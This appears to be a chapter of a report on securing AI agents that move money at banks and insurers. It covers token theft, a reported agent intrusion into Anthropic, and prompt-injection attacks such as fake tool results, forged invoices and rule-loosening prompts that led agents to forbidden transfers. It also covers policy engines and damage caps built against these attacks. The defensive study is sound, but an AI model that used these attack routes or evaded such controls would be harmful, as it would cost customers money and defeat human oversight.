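Banks have a good security argument against customers sharing passwords with agents. A customer's login gives an agent every permission the customer has, with no limit on amount or purpose, and the agent may also read emails and web pages that strangers wrote. The bank can't withdraw the agent's access without changing the customer's password. Pape (2026) reported in June, in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, that two industry leaders said banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer. Criminals also use agents. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations. A bank that lets in any software with the right password would have trouble keeping hostile agents out.

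Liability for an agent's transactions is unsettled. Dunya News's industry source said that a transaction can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared the login. US payment rules generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorised if it was made by someone the customer gave access to, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported that by late November major banks were warning customers that they could have to pay for their agents' mistakes. Albu reports that officials think the law may need clarifying. Bank of America said that it would keep its limits while it worked out who was liable, and that a person should approve money leaving an account.

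The argument for customer choice starts with the low interest banks pay on deposits. US current accounts pay 0.1% on average, according to Albu's summary of a report by the chief economist of the investment company Apollo. An agent could move idle cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, that is $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. An agent would do this for the many customers who never get around to moving the money themselves.

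The same report shows why banks might want to keep agents out even if the agents were safe. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on these would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. Apollo's economist also sees a wider danger, since banks use cheap deposits to fund lending. Supervisors therefore have a reason to watch the flow of deposits, but this concern is separate from whether an agent is secure.

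The security argument justifies blocking agents that use a customer's password, but not agents that have their own identity and a narrow token. Mills reports that most banks already permit or are moving towards read-only access for outside software, which would let an agent find a better savings rate but leave the transfer to the customer. Hong describes a bolder example from August, when the German bank Scalable Capital let customers connect assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to its investment platform. The assistants could prepare trades, which the user then had to approve, but could not make payments or withdraw money. Whether American banks offer something similar will be a fair test of how much of their objection is about security.

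### Proving that a customer gave permission

Several companies are developing ways for an agent to prove what its user has authorised it to do, using a record called a mandate. The payments industry calls the broader effort "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks run on new clients.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a customer authorize an agent's purchase with a signed mandate. Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy a concert ticket for up to $200 by Friday. The customer's phone records those terms in a mandate and signs it with a secret key. When the agent finds a ticket, it sends the mandate with the payment request. The seller and the payment company can check that the signature is genuine and that the purchase fits the terms. Changing $200 to $2,000 would invalidate the signature. The agent never needs the customer's password,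 and the mandate serves as evidence in a later dispute.

A mandate proves what the customer allowed, but not that the agent chose well. A manipulated agent could buy a worthless $190 ticket from a fraudulent seller without breaking the mandate's terms. Card details also need protection in transit. In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams, fraud*).

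Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI customer-service agents, are developing a more general protocol called Poppy. It covers how a personal agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and deals with a company on any kind of task, which could include applying for a mortgage. Hong reported in October that it was still in development. Banks can't currently distinguish an agent the customer sent from one that merely has the customer's password, and a protocol like this would let them do so.

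### Suppliers' connectors and the Salesloft Drift theft

Other companies often store a bank's or insurer's credentials. Suppose the claims insurer buys a service that answers customers' messages. The service reaches the claims system through a connector, a program that links two products, and the supplier stores the token that the connector uses. The supplier probably stores similar tokens for hundreds of other clients. Anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems can use all of them, however well the insurer protects its own passwords.

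That happened in August 2025 to customers of Salesloft, an American sales-software company. Its product Drift is a chat agent for companies' websites, and many clients had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Google's threat researchers reported that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens between 8 and 18 August to export data from clients' Salesforce accounts. The theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, and the security company Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the data stolen from its account.

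An investigation for Salesloft found that the attackers had been in the company's GitHub account, where it kept program code, between March and June. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens that clients had issued to it. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens, including the refresh tokens.

The attackers stole the credentials of Drift's chat agent and used them directly, without needing to manipulate its language model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. They mainly copied data, so the reported damage was to confidentiality. If the same kind of token could approve claims, the attackers could have approved them too.

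One client, the identity software company Okta, reported that attackers had tried a stolen token against its Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This is a single case, but it involved a real attack, unlike most evidence about controls on agents. An insurer could also require its suppliers' connectors to connect only from approved addresses. It should also be able to revoke a supplier's token itself, without waiting for the supplier to notice a theft.

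### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic used, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages.

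Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. It said that some customers' contact and account details were exposed, but not its source code, its models' weights or anyone's conversations with Claude (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). It also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. According to a news summary, AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

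The companies agree that outside agents reached internal data through another company's software, but disagree about how serious this was and whether Cathedral was entitled to do it. Each has an interest in its version, since Cathedral benefits if the break-in looks impressive and Anthropic benefits if it looks minor.

For a bank, the speed matters more than that dispute. The Salesloft attackers' first known access came months before they stole data, so the company had time to notice them but did not. If agents can find a path through a supplier's software in half a day, a yearly review of suppliers is too slow to catch it. The insurer would need to know in advance which connectors can reach its payment system, and be able to shut each one off overnight.

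## Restricting which actions an agent may take

Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Firms usually apply it to employees by job, so every claims handler in a team has the same permissions. An AI agent may act on a stranger's instructions within seconds of reading them, so a firm has good reason to limit it more tightly. Privilege scoping applies least privilege to an agent by tool, parameter, customer, amount and time.

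### A permission set for the claims agent

The hypothetical insurer limits its claims agent to £500 per claim and 60 claims an hour. It could also specify more fully which actions the agent may take.

| Layer | What the claims agent may do |
|---|---|
| Tools | Read a policy, read a claim's documents, record a decision, pay a claim or pass it to staff. The agent has no tool for opening claims, changing bank details or deleting records |
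| Parameters | Give a claim number and an amount when it pays. The payment program takes the account from the policy record |
| Customer or claim | Open only the claim it is working on and the policy behind that claim |
| Amount | Pay each claim once, up to £500 and never more than the cover left on the policy |
| Time | Keep these permissions until the payment leaves, and for ten minutes at most |

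Removing a tool is the most reliable of these restrictions, because no text in an invoice can make the agent use a tool it doesn't have. Restricting a tool's parameters can be nearly as effective. If the payment tool has no field for an account number, a forged invoice can't redirect the money to a new account, even if the model accepts everything in it.

With these permissions in place, the insurer's software would treat some likely requests as follows.

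| The agent tries to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay £450 to an account printed on an invoice | Refused | The agent can't choose the account |
| Open a second claim so that it can pay £900 in two halves | Refused | The agent has no tool for opening claims |
| Read a neighbour's burglary claim | Refused | It is a different claim |
| Pay £900 for a ruined floor | Sent to staff | The amount is over £500 |
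| Pay £450 for an invented leak | Allowed | The claim is open, and the amount and account fit the rules |
| Pay £430 after misreading £48.00 as £480 | Allowed | The amount and account fit the rules |
| Reject a valid claim | Allowed | The agent may record decisions |

The three allowed actions are all harmful. The rules can check the size and destination of a payment, but they can't check whether a washing machine leaked. Lowering the limit to £200 would send the £450 claim to staff, but the average claim is £200, so they would also have to review a large share of the honest claims. The wrongly rejected claim is easy to overlook because no money leaves the insurer. The simplest remedy is to let the agent approve claims but not reject them.

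Even so, the permissions would considerably reduce the insurer's risk by stopping a hidden instruction from sending money to a stranger or changing the bank details on a policy. An attacker would need a policy and an open claim, and the money would go to the account on that policy. This is close to ordinary claims fraud, which insurers already know how to investigate. A dishonest policyholder could still make many small claims, so the insurer also needs limits on the total paid.

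Permissions can also depend on how far a task has progressed. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether groups of agents stay within their authority, includes a complete permission set for an agent that pays a company's suppliers. The agent may use six of its 12 tools straight away, for example to compare bills with purchase orders and draft a batch of payments. Four more, including the payment tool, become available only after the user approves the batch. The agent may never use the other two, which search a policy manual and read team announcements. The task needs neither of these harmless-looking tools, and each would give the agent more text to read.

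### How a policy engine checks a tool call

An insurer could write these permissions into the model's instructions, but a hidden instruction might override them there. A policy engine is ordinary rule-based software that allows or refuses each tool call, whatever the model says. For the false £450 claim, it would work like this:

1. The model proposes a tool call, "pay claim 7316, £450".
2. The program around the model passes the call to the policy engine instead of the payment system.
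3. The engine looks up the claim in the insurer's own records. It finds whether the claim is open, what the insurer has already paid on it, how much cover is left and which account is on the policy.
4. The engine compares the call with the rules. It then allows the call, refuses it or sends it to a member of staff.
5. The engine records the call and the rule that decided it, and the model receives the result as text.

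The EFR recommends such an engine for its example of the bank agent that an attacker tricks into misusing a refund tool. The engine would block any refund that changed the beneficiary's account number or exceeded a preset threshold. Only an agent with explicit permission to write refunds could call the tool, and the bank would log every attempt and raise an alert. The EFR also recommends stricter rules for tools that write than for tools that read. It reports no tests of these controls.

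Refunds suit a policy engine unusually well because the engine can check the whole request against the bank's records of who paid, from which account and how much. An insurance claim depends on a new fact, such as a leak, that the insurer's records don't contain. The EFR's rules would therefore give an insurer less protection on claims than they would give a bank on refunds.

### Why the check must not rely on the model

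The EFR advises against relying "on LLM reasoning alone" to check an agent's intent. If a model judges whether its own payment follows the rules, the text that misled it about a claim can also mislead it about the rules.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested a policy engine against attacks from a public competition. The competition, held in 2026, offered $6,500 in prizes to people who could talk an agent in a simulated bank into a forbidden transfer. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attacks against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without the engine. At the three levels of the competition where the rules allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 trials without the engine and none in 69,297 trials with it.

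In 112 of the 140 forbidden transfers, the attacker had typed a fake result from the bank's recipient-checking tool. Seven of the models accepted it and treated the recipient as already checked. The attack failed against the engine because the engine looked up the recipient in the actual list without using the conversation.

For the same reason, the engine should not use records that the agent can change. If a rule requires a fraud check before any payment, the engine should look for the result in the fraud system, not in the claim file, where the agent might have written "done". Even the bank account listed on the policy is only partly reliable, because a thief who has taken over a customer's online account can change it. The insurer could send a claim to staff if anyone has changed the bank account in the past month.

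Uchibeke's test comes closer to a bank's payments than most, but every request came from an attacker, so it doesn't measure how often the engine would block a legitimate payment. The engine did allow payments in 25,370 trials, so it didn't reach zero by refusing everything. Nearly all these payments came from one level, whose rules allowed a single recipient. About 79% of the attacks at that level led the models alone to request a transfer, almost always to that recipient. Uchibeke does not judge whether those payments were legitimate. Any illegitimate ones would resemble the false claim under £500, which the rules allow.

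The forbidden transfers were also rare without the engine, at about 0.2% of trials, and 67 of them came from one attacker's session. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the engine, but he has published the data so others can recount the results. His earlier *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that attackers failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive policy. That policy did not allow the agent to pay anyone, so the result shows that the engine ran but not that it could tell good payments from bad. The paper also reports a median delay of 53 milliseconds per decision, which would make no practical difference to an insurance claim.

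The quality of the rules also matters. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four engines on 33 variants of harmful tool calls. An engine that only checked which tool the agent was using would have let through 27. Simple checks on the parameters let through 18, because an attacker could disguise a forbidden value by writing it in an unexpected format. More careful checks let through six. An engine that tied every permission to the user's task and also restricted where confidential data could go let through one.

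A bank could easily miss the difference between simple and careful checks. In the simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, the two performed equally well until the attacker began trying variants. The simple checks then failed in 85% of campaigns of up to 25 attempts, compared with 31% for the careful ones.

Two small open models were also tested behind the task-bound engine. The models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the engine let only 1.3% and 7.7% through. The engine could therefore provide strong protection even when the model was easily fooled. Most of the remaining harm in the simulations came from permitted actions, such as putting a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write, and more checks on parameters would not have prevented it.

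### Progent: permissions that change with the task

A fixed permission set suits an agent that does one job, but a general assistant needs different permissions for each request and may not know which ones until it has started. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy engine designed for this case.

In Progent, each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its parameters, for example "allow a payment if the claim is 7316 and the amount is at most £500". Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow one, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model drafts the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data. As the agent works, the same model may propose changes to the rules.

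Those later changes are risky because the drafting model may by then have read an attacker's text. Progent therefore applies new rules automatically only if they allow no tool call that the old rules forbade. It checks this with a solver, a program that can prove whether any values satisfy a logical formula. If the solver finds a call that the new rules allow and the old rules forbid, the change needs approval. In the carpet claim, lowering the payment limit from £500 to £130 would take effect at once, but adding a tool for changing bank details would need approval.

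Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark with simulated banking tasks, and on ASB, another benchmark. They automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. When a person instead reviewed the initial rules and each request for more permissions, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes were requests for more permissions, so the reviewer would have had little to do.

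Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as useful as before. Usefulness fell much more when Narisetty, Kore and colleagues reran part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B (*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, 2026). The table gives their averages over three runs. The last two columns give the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

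| Area | Attacks that succeeded, without Progent | With Progent | Tasks completed, without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In office work, Progent halved the number of completed tasks, although no attacks succeeded even without it. In banking, it did not reduce the number of completed tasks. This is encouraging for banks, but there were only eight user tasks per area, and the model failed most of the banking tasks even without Progent. The small model also drafted the rules, probably less well than GPT-4o. Progent required about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

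Narisetty and colleagues also tried an attack meant to persuade the drafting model to loosen the rules. It succeeded in 2.6% of cases on average and 3.7% in banking, and did no better overall than the standard attack. They used one hand-written attack and accept that a stronger one might succeed. They also sell agent security. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted their attacks to each defence. Of the five defences that had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent withstood the adapted ones.

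Progent guarantees that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but the guarantee doesn't cover harm done within those permissions. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because no rule on tool calls could distinguish the hotels. The false £450 claim would be outside the guarantee for the same reason. Progent also doesn't address false or misleading text that the agent writes to a user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

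### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, prevents untrusted text from affecting the agent's choice of actions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan, while the other reads the untrusted material but can't use tools.

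For the carpet claim, the planning model would receive the insurer's instruction to settle claim 7316. It would then write a short program to fetch the policy and invoice, get the invoice's date and amount, check the date against the cover, subtract £50 and pay. The reading model would extract the date and amount from the invoice. Another program, the interpreter, would carry out the plan, labelling each value with its source and applying a rule before every tool call. Text in the invoice couldn't add a step, because the plan would be complete before either model received the invoice.

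According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence, and no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. They give no attack success rate for the undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much model input and output. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, put its completion rate at 67%, probably because the two figures come from different versions of the CaMeL paper or different models.

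CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers no protection if a claims handler pastes a stranger's text into that request. It also doesn't stop the reading model from producing a misleading summary. Information can still leak indirectly, for example if an error appears only when a secret has a certain value.

The most important gap for an insurer is that an attacker can change the values that fill in the agent's plan. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a CaMeL agent in a simulated home to give door access to a relative whose identity number was in a message. An attacker altered the message, and the agent followed its plan exactly but gave access to the attacker. Tallam and Miller, however, describe CaMeL as rejecting any tool call that uses untrusted data. The difference probably depends on the rules for each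 tool, which an insurer would also have to set. If its rules reject every value from an invoice, the agent can't pay claims, but if they accept the amount, a claimant can inflate it.

*SPA* (2026), a newer design that also plans first, shows the size of this trade-off. Without rules on the flow of data, four attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, all in banking. With the rules, none succeeded, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The rules stopped about half of the runs, typically because the plan used untrusted data as a parameter of a sensitive tool.

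*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof for a stricter version of the idea. It shows that permanently withdrawing every tool an injection could misuse, as soon as the agent reads untrusted text, is enough to protect against injections that aim at a single tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. The proof excludes, for example, a model that uses a secret to decide when to obey and a planner that is itself untrustworthy. Under this rule, the claims agent would lose its payment tool when it opened the invoice, so the insurer would need staff or a separate program to make the payment.

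### Mandatory access control

In operating systems, mandatory access control means an administrator sets rules that individual users and programs can't change. Ji and colleagues applied this idea to agents in January 2026 with a framework called SEAgent.

SEAgent's rules refer to tools by their labels, so an administrator can add a tool by labelling it, without writing new rules. The labels describe what a tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy and private. While the agent works, SEAgent uses a graph to record how information passes between tools, databases and other agents. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write that follows a read from an unchecked outside source.

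On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero overall and from 51.39% to zero in the banking area. Ji and colleagues measured its effect on ordinary tool use on a different benchmark, which contained no attacks. The share of correct tool calls there fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. But they don't report how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the agent could still complete under the rules that stopped every attack.

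SEAgent's rule would stop the claims agent from working, because it would block every payment that followed an invoice. An invoice comes from an unchecked outside source, and a payment is a sensitive write. When SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks that used Wikipedia, Ji and colleagues suggested labelling Wikipedia as trusted. An insurer can't honestly label claimants' documents as trusted. It could instead write an exception for payments to the account on the policy, but that would leave it with roughly the permission set above.

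SEAgent's results also depend on correct labels, which a language model drafted and people corrected. The framework assumes that tools are trustworthy and that agents break rules only when outside text prompts them to. An agent that split a claim in two to meet a deadline would fall outside those assumptions. Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches. If an insurer added a payment tool and gave it the wrong label, SEAgent might let every payment through, while Progent would block the tool until someone wrote a rule for it.

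### Writing rules for open-ended work

All of these designs need a person or a model to decide in advance what the agent should be able to do. AgentDojo makes this look easier than it is. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. In the others, a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan.

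Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning. The tasks average seven steps and 33 available tools, compared with about three steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. They also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness because it depends on the first plan. Progent also completed far fewer tasks, because accurate rules are harder to write for a larger set of tools. *PlanGuard* (2026) similarly had false alarm rates of 27% and 38% on two sets of tests when it blocked every action that did not match a plan made in advance.

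Restrictions have disrupted routine work much less. The filter and rules that Zhao and colleagues tested interrupted only about 1% of tool calls in ordinary tasks, though most of those tasks may never have involved the resources that the rules protected. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a policy engine tested on simulated airline and retail customer service, where the company already has written rules on matters such as cancellations. When agents broke a rule, FORGE improved compliance without reducing the number of tasks they completed. Its median decision took less than a millisecond.

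Household claims are closer to customer service than to the tasks in AgentDyn. The claims agent handles about 400 claims a day with the same few tools, and the insurer already has written limits on who may approve what. But some claims won't fit the rules, such as when a solicitor asks the insurer to divide a payment between two owners who have separated. If 5% of claims (an invented figure) didn't fit, the engine would send about 20 a day to staff. That would be a reasonable workload, and the insurer wouldn't need a rule for every case.

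The conditions in an insurance policy are harder to turn into rules. A program can check that a date falls within the period of cover, but not whether damage was "sudden" or the result of years of neglect. The model has to make that judgement, and the engine that enforces the rules can't verify it from the conclusion alone.

The insurer can also make the agent's actions easier to restrict by giving it narrow instructions. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user lets the material the agent reads determine which action it takes. "Settle claim 7316 under the policy terms" is a much safer instruction than "deal with today's emails", because the insurer can check each tool call against it.

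### Permissions that grow and rules drafted by a model

An agent's permissions can become too broad over time, even if they were appropriate at first. Suppose a winter storm brings in hundreds of claims, and the insurer raises the agent's payment limit from £500 to £1,000 for a week. Customers don't complain when a limit is too high, so the insurer may forget to lower it again. Each false claim could then cost twice as much. The EFR calls this "drift" and warns that new tools, instructions or policies can also give an agent more autonomy than the firm approved.

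SEAgent can make drift worse. An administrator can set it to ask the user before some risky actions, and the user may reply "always allow this pattern". SEAgent then adds a permanent exception that overrides the general rules. Each exception may be sensible, but nobody has to review them together. Letting users add exceptions also weakens the main advantage of mandatory access control, which is that users can't change the rules.

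An expiry date on every exception would have returned the storm limit to £500 automatically. The insurer could also borrow Progent's method of comparison, using a solver to compare today's rules with the set that managers last approved and find any tool call that only today's rules allow. Managers would then see that the agent can now pay £1,000, without reading every rule. Tallam and Miller recommend keeping rules in one central system, because a large organisation may have hundreds of connected programs, each with its own inconsistent or duplicated rules.

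Using a language model to draft the rules would save a great deal of work, but a manipulated model might draft a rule that allows the attacker's payment, which the policy engine was meant to prevent. Progent therefore has the model draft the first rules only from the trusted request, and any later loosening needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, the first rules, without later changes, reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

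This reply deals with manipulation better than with the model's own mistakes. A model can draft a rule that is too loose even when there is no attacker, and the solver will then protect that rule. On ASB, most of the attacks that got past the drafted rules used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Rules that Shi and colleagues wrote by hand stopped all of them.

An insurer doesn't need new rules for every claim, so it can use model-drafted rules more cautiously than Progent does. The model could draft one set of rules for each type of claim, and staff could correct and approve each set before any agent used it. The insurer could then test the rules on last year's roughly 100,000 closed claims to see which honest payments they would have blocked and which known frauds they would have allowed.

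## Limiting the damage from a wrong action

A false £450 claim can pass every rule that checks actions one at a time, because the rules allow its amount and destination. A firm that gives an agent write access therefore has to expect some wrong actions to get through, and to limit the damage they can do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it can do, through a fault or under an attacker's control, before it is stopped.

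### A bound on payments

For payments, a firm can work out the blast radius from four numbers:

loss ≤ the smaller of (*c* × *r* × *t*) and *A*

Here *c* is the cap per payment, *r* is the number of payments allowed per hour, *t* is the number of hours until the agent stops, and *A* is the aggregate cap, the most the agent may pay in total over a period such as a day. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every payment is wrong and equal to *c*.

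The table illustrates it with the hypothetical insurer's claims agent, which may pay up to £500 per claim and up to 60 claims an hour.

| Situation | Calculation | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| One agent runs for four hours with no daily cap | £500 × 60 × 4 | £120,000 |
| The same, with a daily cap of £100,000 | The cap applies | £100,000 |
| One agent stops after 30 minutes | £500 × 60 × 0.5 | £15,000 |
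| Five agents with the same flaw stop after 30 minutes | 5 × £15,000 | £75,000 |
| The same five agents share one limit of 60 payments an hour | £500 × 60 × 0.5 | £15,000 |

The daily cap makes little difference over four hours, and stopping the agent sooner reduces the damage far more. The agent pays out about £80,000 on an ordinary day, so a cap much below £100,000 would leave honest customers unpaid on busy days. The five agents would also stay under a shared daily cap of £100,000, so they need to share the hourly limit instead.

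A daily cap is more useful when nobody is watching. A thief who stole the agent's password on a Friday evening could take £1.89 million by Monday morning under the hourly limit alone. With the daily cap of £100,000, if honest claims had already used £80,000 of Friday's allowance, the thief could take £20,000 on Friday and £100,000 on each of the next three days, or £320,000 in all. A lower cap for weekends would reduce the loss further.

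Caps are weakest against slow theft. The insurer's ordinary payments are £20,000 a day below its cap, so an attacker could steal that much every day without exceeding the cap, taking £5 million over 250 working days. Somebody would presumably notice the rising cost of claims long before then, but the cap would not reveal the theft.

### Damage that a money limit misses

The bound covers only money the agent itself sends. Suppose the insurer has another agent that reads customers' letters and updates their policies, and a flaw makes it change the bank details on 300 policies in an afternoon. It has paid nobody, so no payment cap applies. The loss comes months later, when the claims agent or a member of staff pays valid claims to the wrong accounts. On household claims averaging £200, the total might be small, but a life insurer could lose £150,000 on a single death claim.

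A single wrong edit to a policy's terms can be expensive. If an agent wrongly removes a flood exclusion, the insurer may face a claim for a whole house, and if it wrongly adds one, a family may be left without cover they paid for. Deleted records take up staff time and delay claims. Leaked medical files harm customers in ways that are hard to measure in money.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can undo them. They set three conditions for a full restoration:

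- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever has to restore it can do so without another person's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An altered policy term might meet all three conditions for an hour, then fail the last one when the customer receives the new policy document. A leak fails that last condition immediately, and having a backup does not help.

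Sorting real tools into these classes is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. Of the 148 tools rated in the review, 73 changed class, 67 of them to a class whose actions are harder to undo. The review was not independent, so it can't establish which ratings were right. But an insurer that classifies its own tools should expect its staff to disagree, and should probably use the more cautious rating until they agree.

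The insurer can also set limits in units other than money. It might let the letter-reading agent change the bank details on no more than five policies an hour and open no more than 60 customer files. With the five-policy limit, the flaw would affect about 20 policies in a four-hour afternoon instead of 300.

### Controls on a transaction

The EFR recommends all seven controls below but reports no tests of them. Several work less well when the agent sends instant payments.

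| Control | Purpose | With instant payments |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary allow-list | Restricts payments to approved accounts | Works, because the check comes first |
| Holding period | Gives staff time to cancel | Works only if the firm delays sending, and so gives up the speed |
| Idempotency key | Prevents the same request from paying twice | Works until the key expires |
| Two-phase commit | Makes several systems complete a change together or not at all | Fails once the money has left |
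| Compensating entry | Reverses the effect of an earlier entry | Fails unless the recipient returns the money |
| Segmented environments | Keep an agent away from systems it doesn't need | Work, except for an agent whose job is to pay |
| Circuit breaker | Suspends the agent automatically | Stops later payments but can't recall earlier ones |

A beneficiary allow-list offers little protection if an attacker can easily get an account added to it. If the letter-reading agent can add an account and the claims agent can pay it, an attacker has to fool both, but one forged letter followed by one forged invoice might be enough. The insurer could have staff confirm each new account by calling the customer on a number already on file.

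A holding period in effect shortens *t*. Suppose every payment waits two hours before it leaves, and staff discover a fault after four hours and cancel the payments still waiting. Only the payments from the first two hours will have gone out, so the largest loss falls from £120,000 to £60,000. If staff discover the fault within two hours, the insurer loses nothing. Most claimants would hardly notice a two-hour wait for a carpet payment, but it could matter a great deal to a customer stranded abroad, so the insurer might hold only payments to recently changed accounts.

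An idempotency key is a label that identifies one intended payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the payment system returns the result of the first instead of paying again. Agents need this protection more than most software. According to *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a model may repeat a tool call because the first one timed out, because the result didn't show whether the call had worked, or because the record of the call no longer fitted in its input.

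The model should not choose the key. *Mnemosyne* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to charge a hotel deposit twice by attaching a new key to the second request. The system refuses the second charge because it also checks which debt a payment would settle, and a payment for that debt is already arranged. The insurer could likewise build each key from the claim number. This wouldn't catch an agent that splits one claim into two, since each half would have its own number.

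Keys also expire, and a repeated request that arrives after its key has expired looks new. Sharma (2026), in *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files*, studied payment software that crashes, restarts and repeats the work done since it last saved its progress. The longest gap between a payment and its repeat is roughly the sum of the time since the last save, the outage, the restart and the time needed to clear the backlog. Sharma assumes that clearing the backlog takes about as long as the outage and restart did. A 45-minute outage then gives a gap of about an hour and a half, which is safe with a key that lasts 24 hours. By the same formula, an outage of about 12 hours would give a gap longer than the key lasts, and some customers could receive their money twice.

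Sharma ran 16 such scenarios with a simulated payment provider, and each ended as predicted. The second charge did not occur when the provider kept its keys indefinitely. Sharma generated the 630 sets of configuration files in the study, so the results don't measure how common the fault is at real firms. A tester who simulated outages of only five minutes would have found 15% of these faults.

### Committing and undoing

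Two-phase commit prevents a change from being left half finished. A coordinating program first checks whether each system, such as the claims file and the ledger, can complete its part. It then makes the change in all of them, or cancels it if any system can't. This keeps the insurer's records from showing a claim as paid in one place and unpaid in another. But the claimant's bank isn't part of this process, and Sharma points out that two-phase commit can't take back a payment that has already gone to an outside provider.

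The practical way to limit the damage from a wrong action is to send the payment last. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The program carries out reversible actions immediately and undoes them if a later step fails. It holds irreversible actions, such as emails and transfers, until every other step has succeeded. In a test with emails, it blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

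Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of an agent's tool calls fail in simulated retail tasks. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of the tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 0–7% under most of the alternatives. A simpler method, which restores the agent to a saved point and repeats its steps, reached 53%, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 30 tasks. But that method can't recall a sent email, so holding irreversible actions helps in such cases. Atomix doesn't judge whether an action is sensible, so a false claim that passes every step would still go out.

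After a wrong change takes effect, a firm can try to compensate for it. An opposite entry in the insurer's ledger would show that the claimant owes £450 for a false claim, but it wouldn't bring back the money. Compensation is also harder when other agents have acted on the mistake. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a reverse action for every action that changes an outside system, and says that reversing one agent's work may mean coordinating with others. If a pricing agent has raised the claimant's premium because of the £450 claim, somebody has to reverse the increase too.

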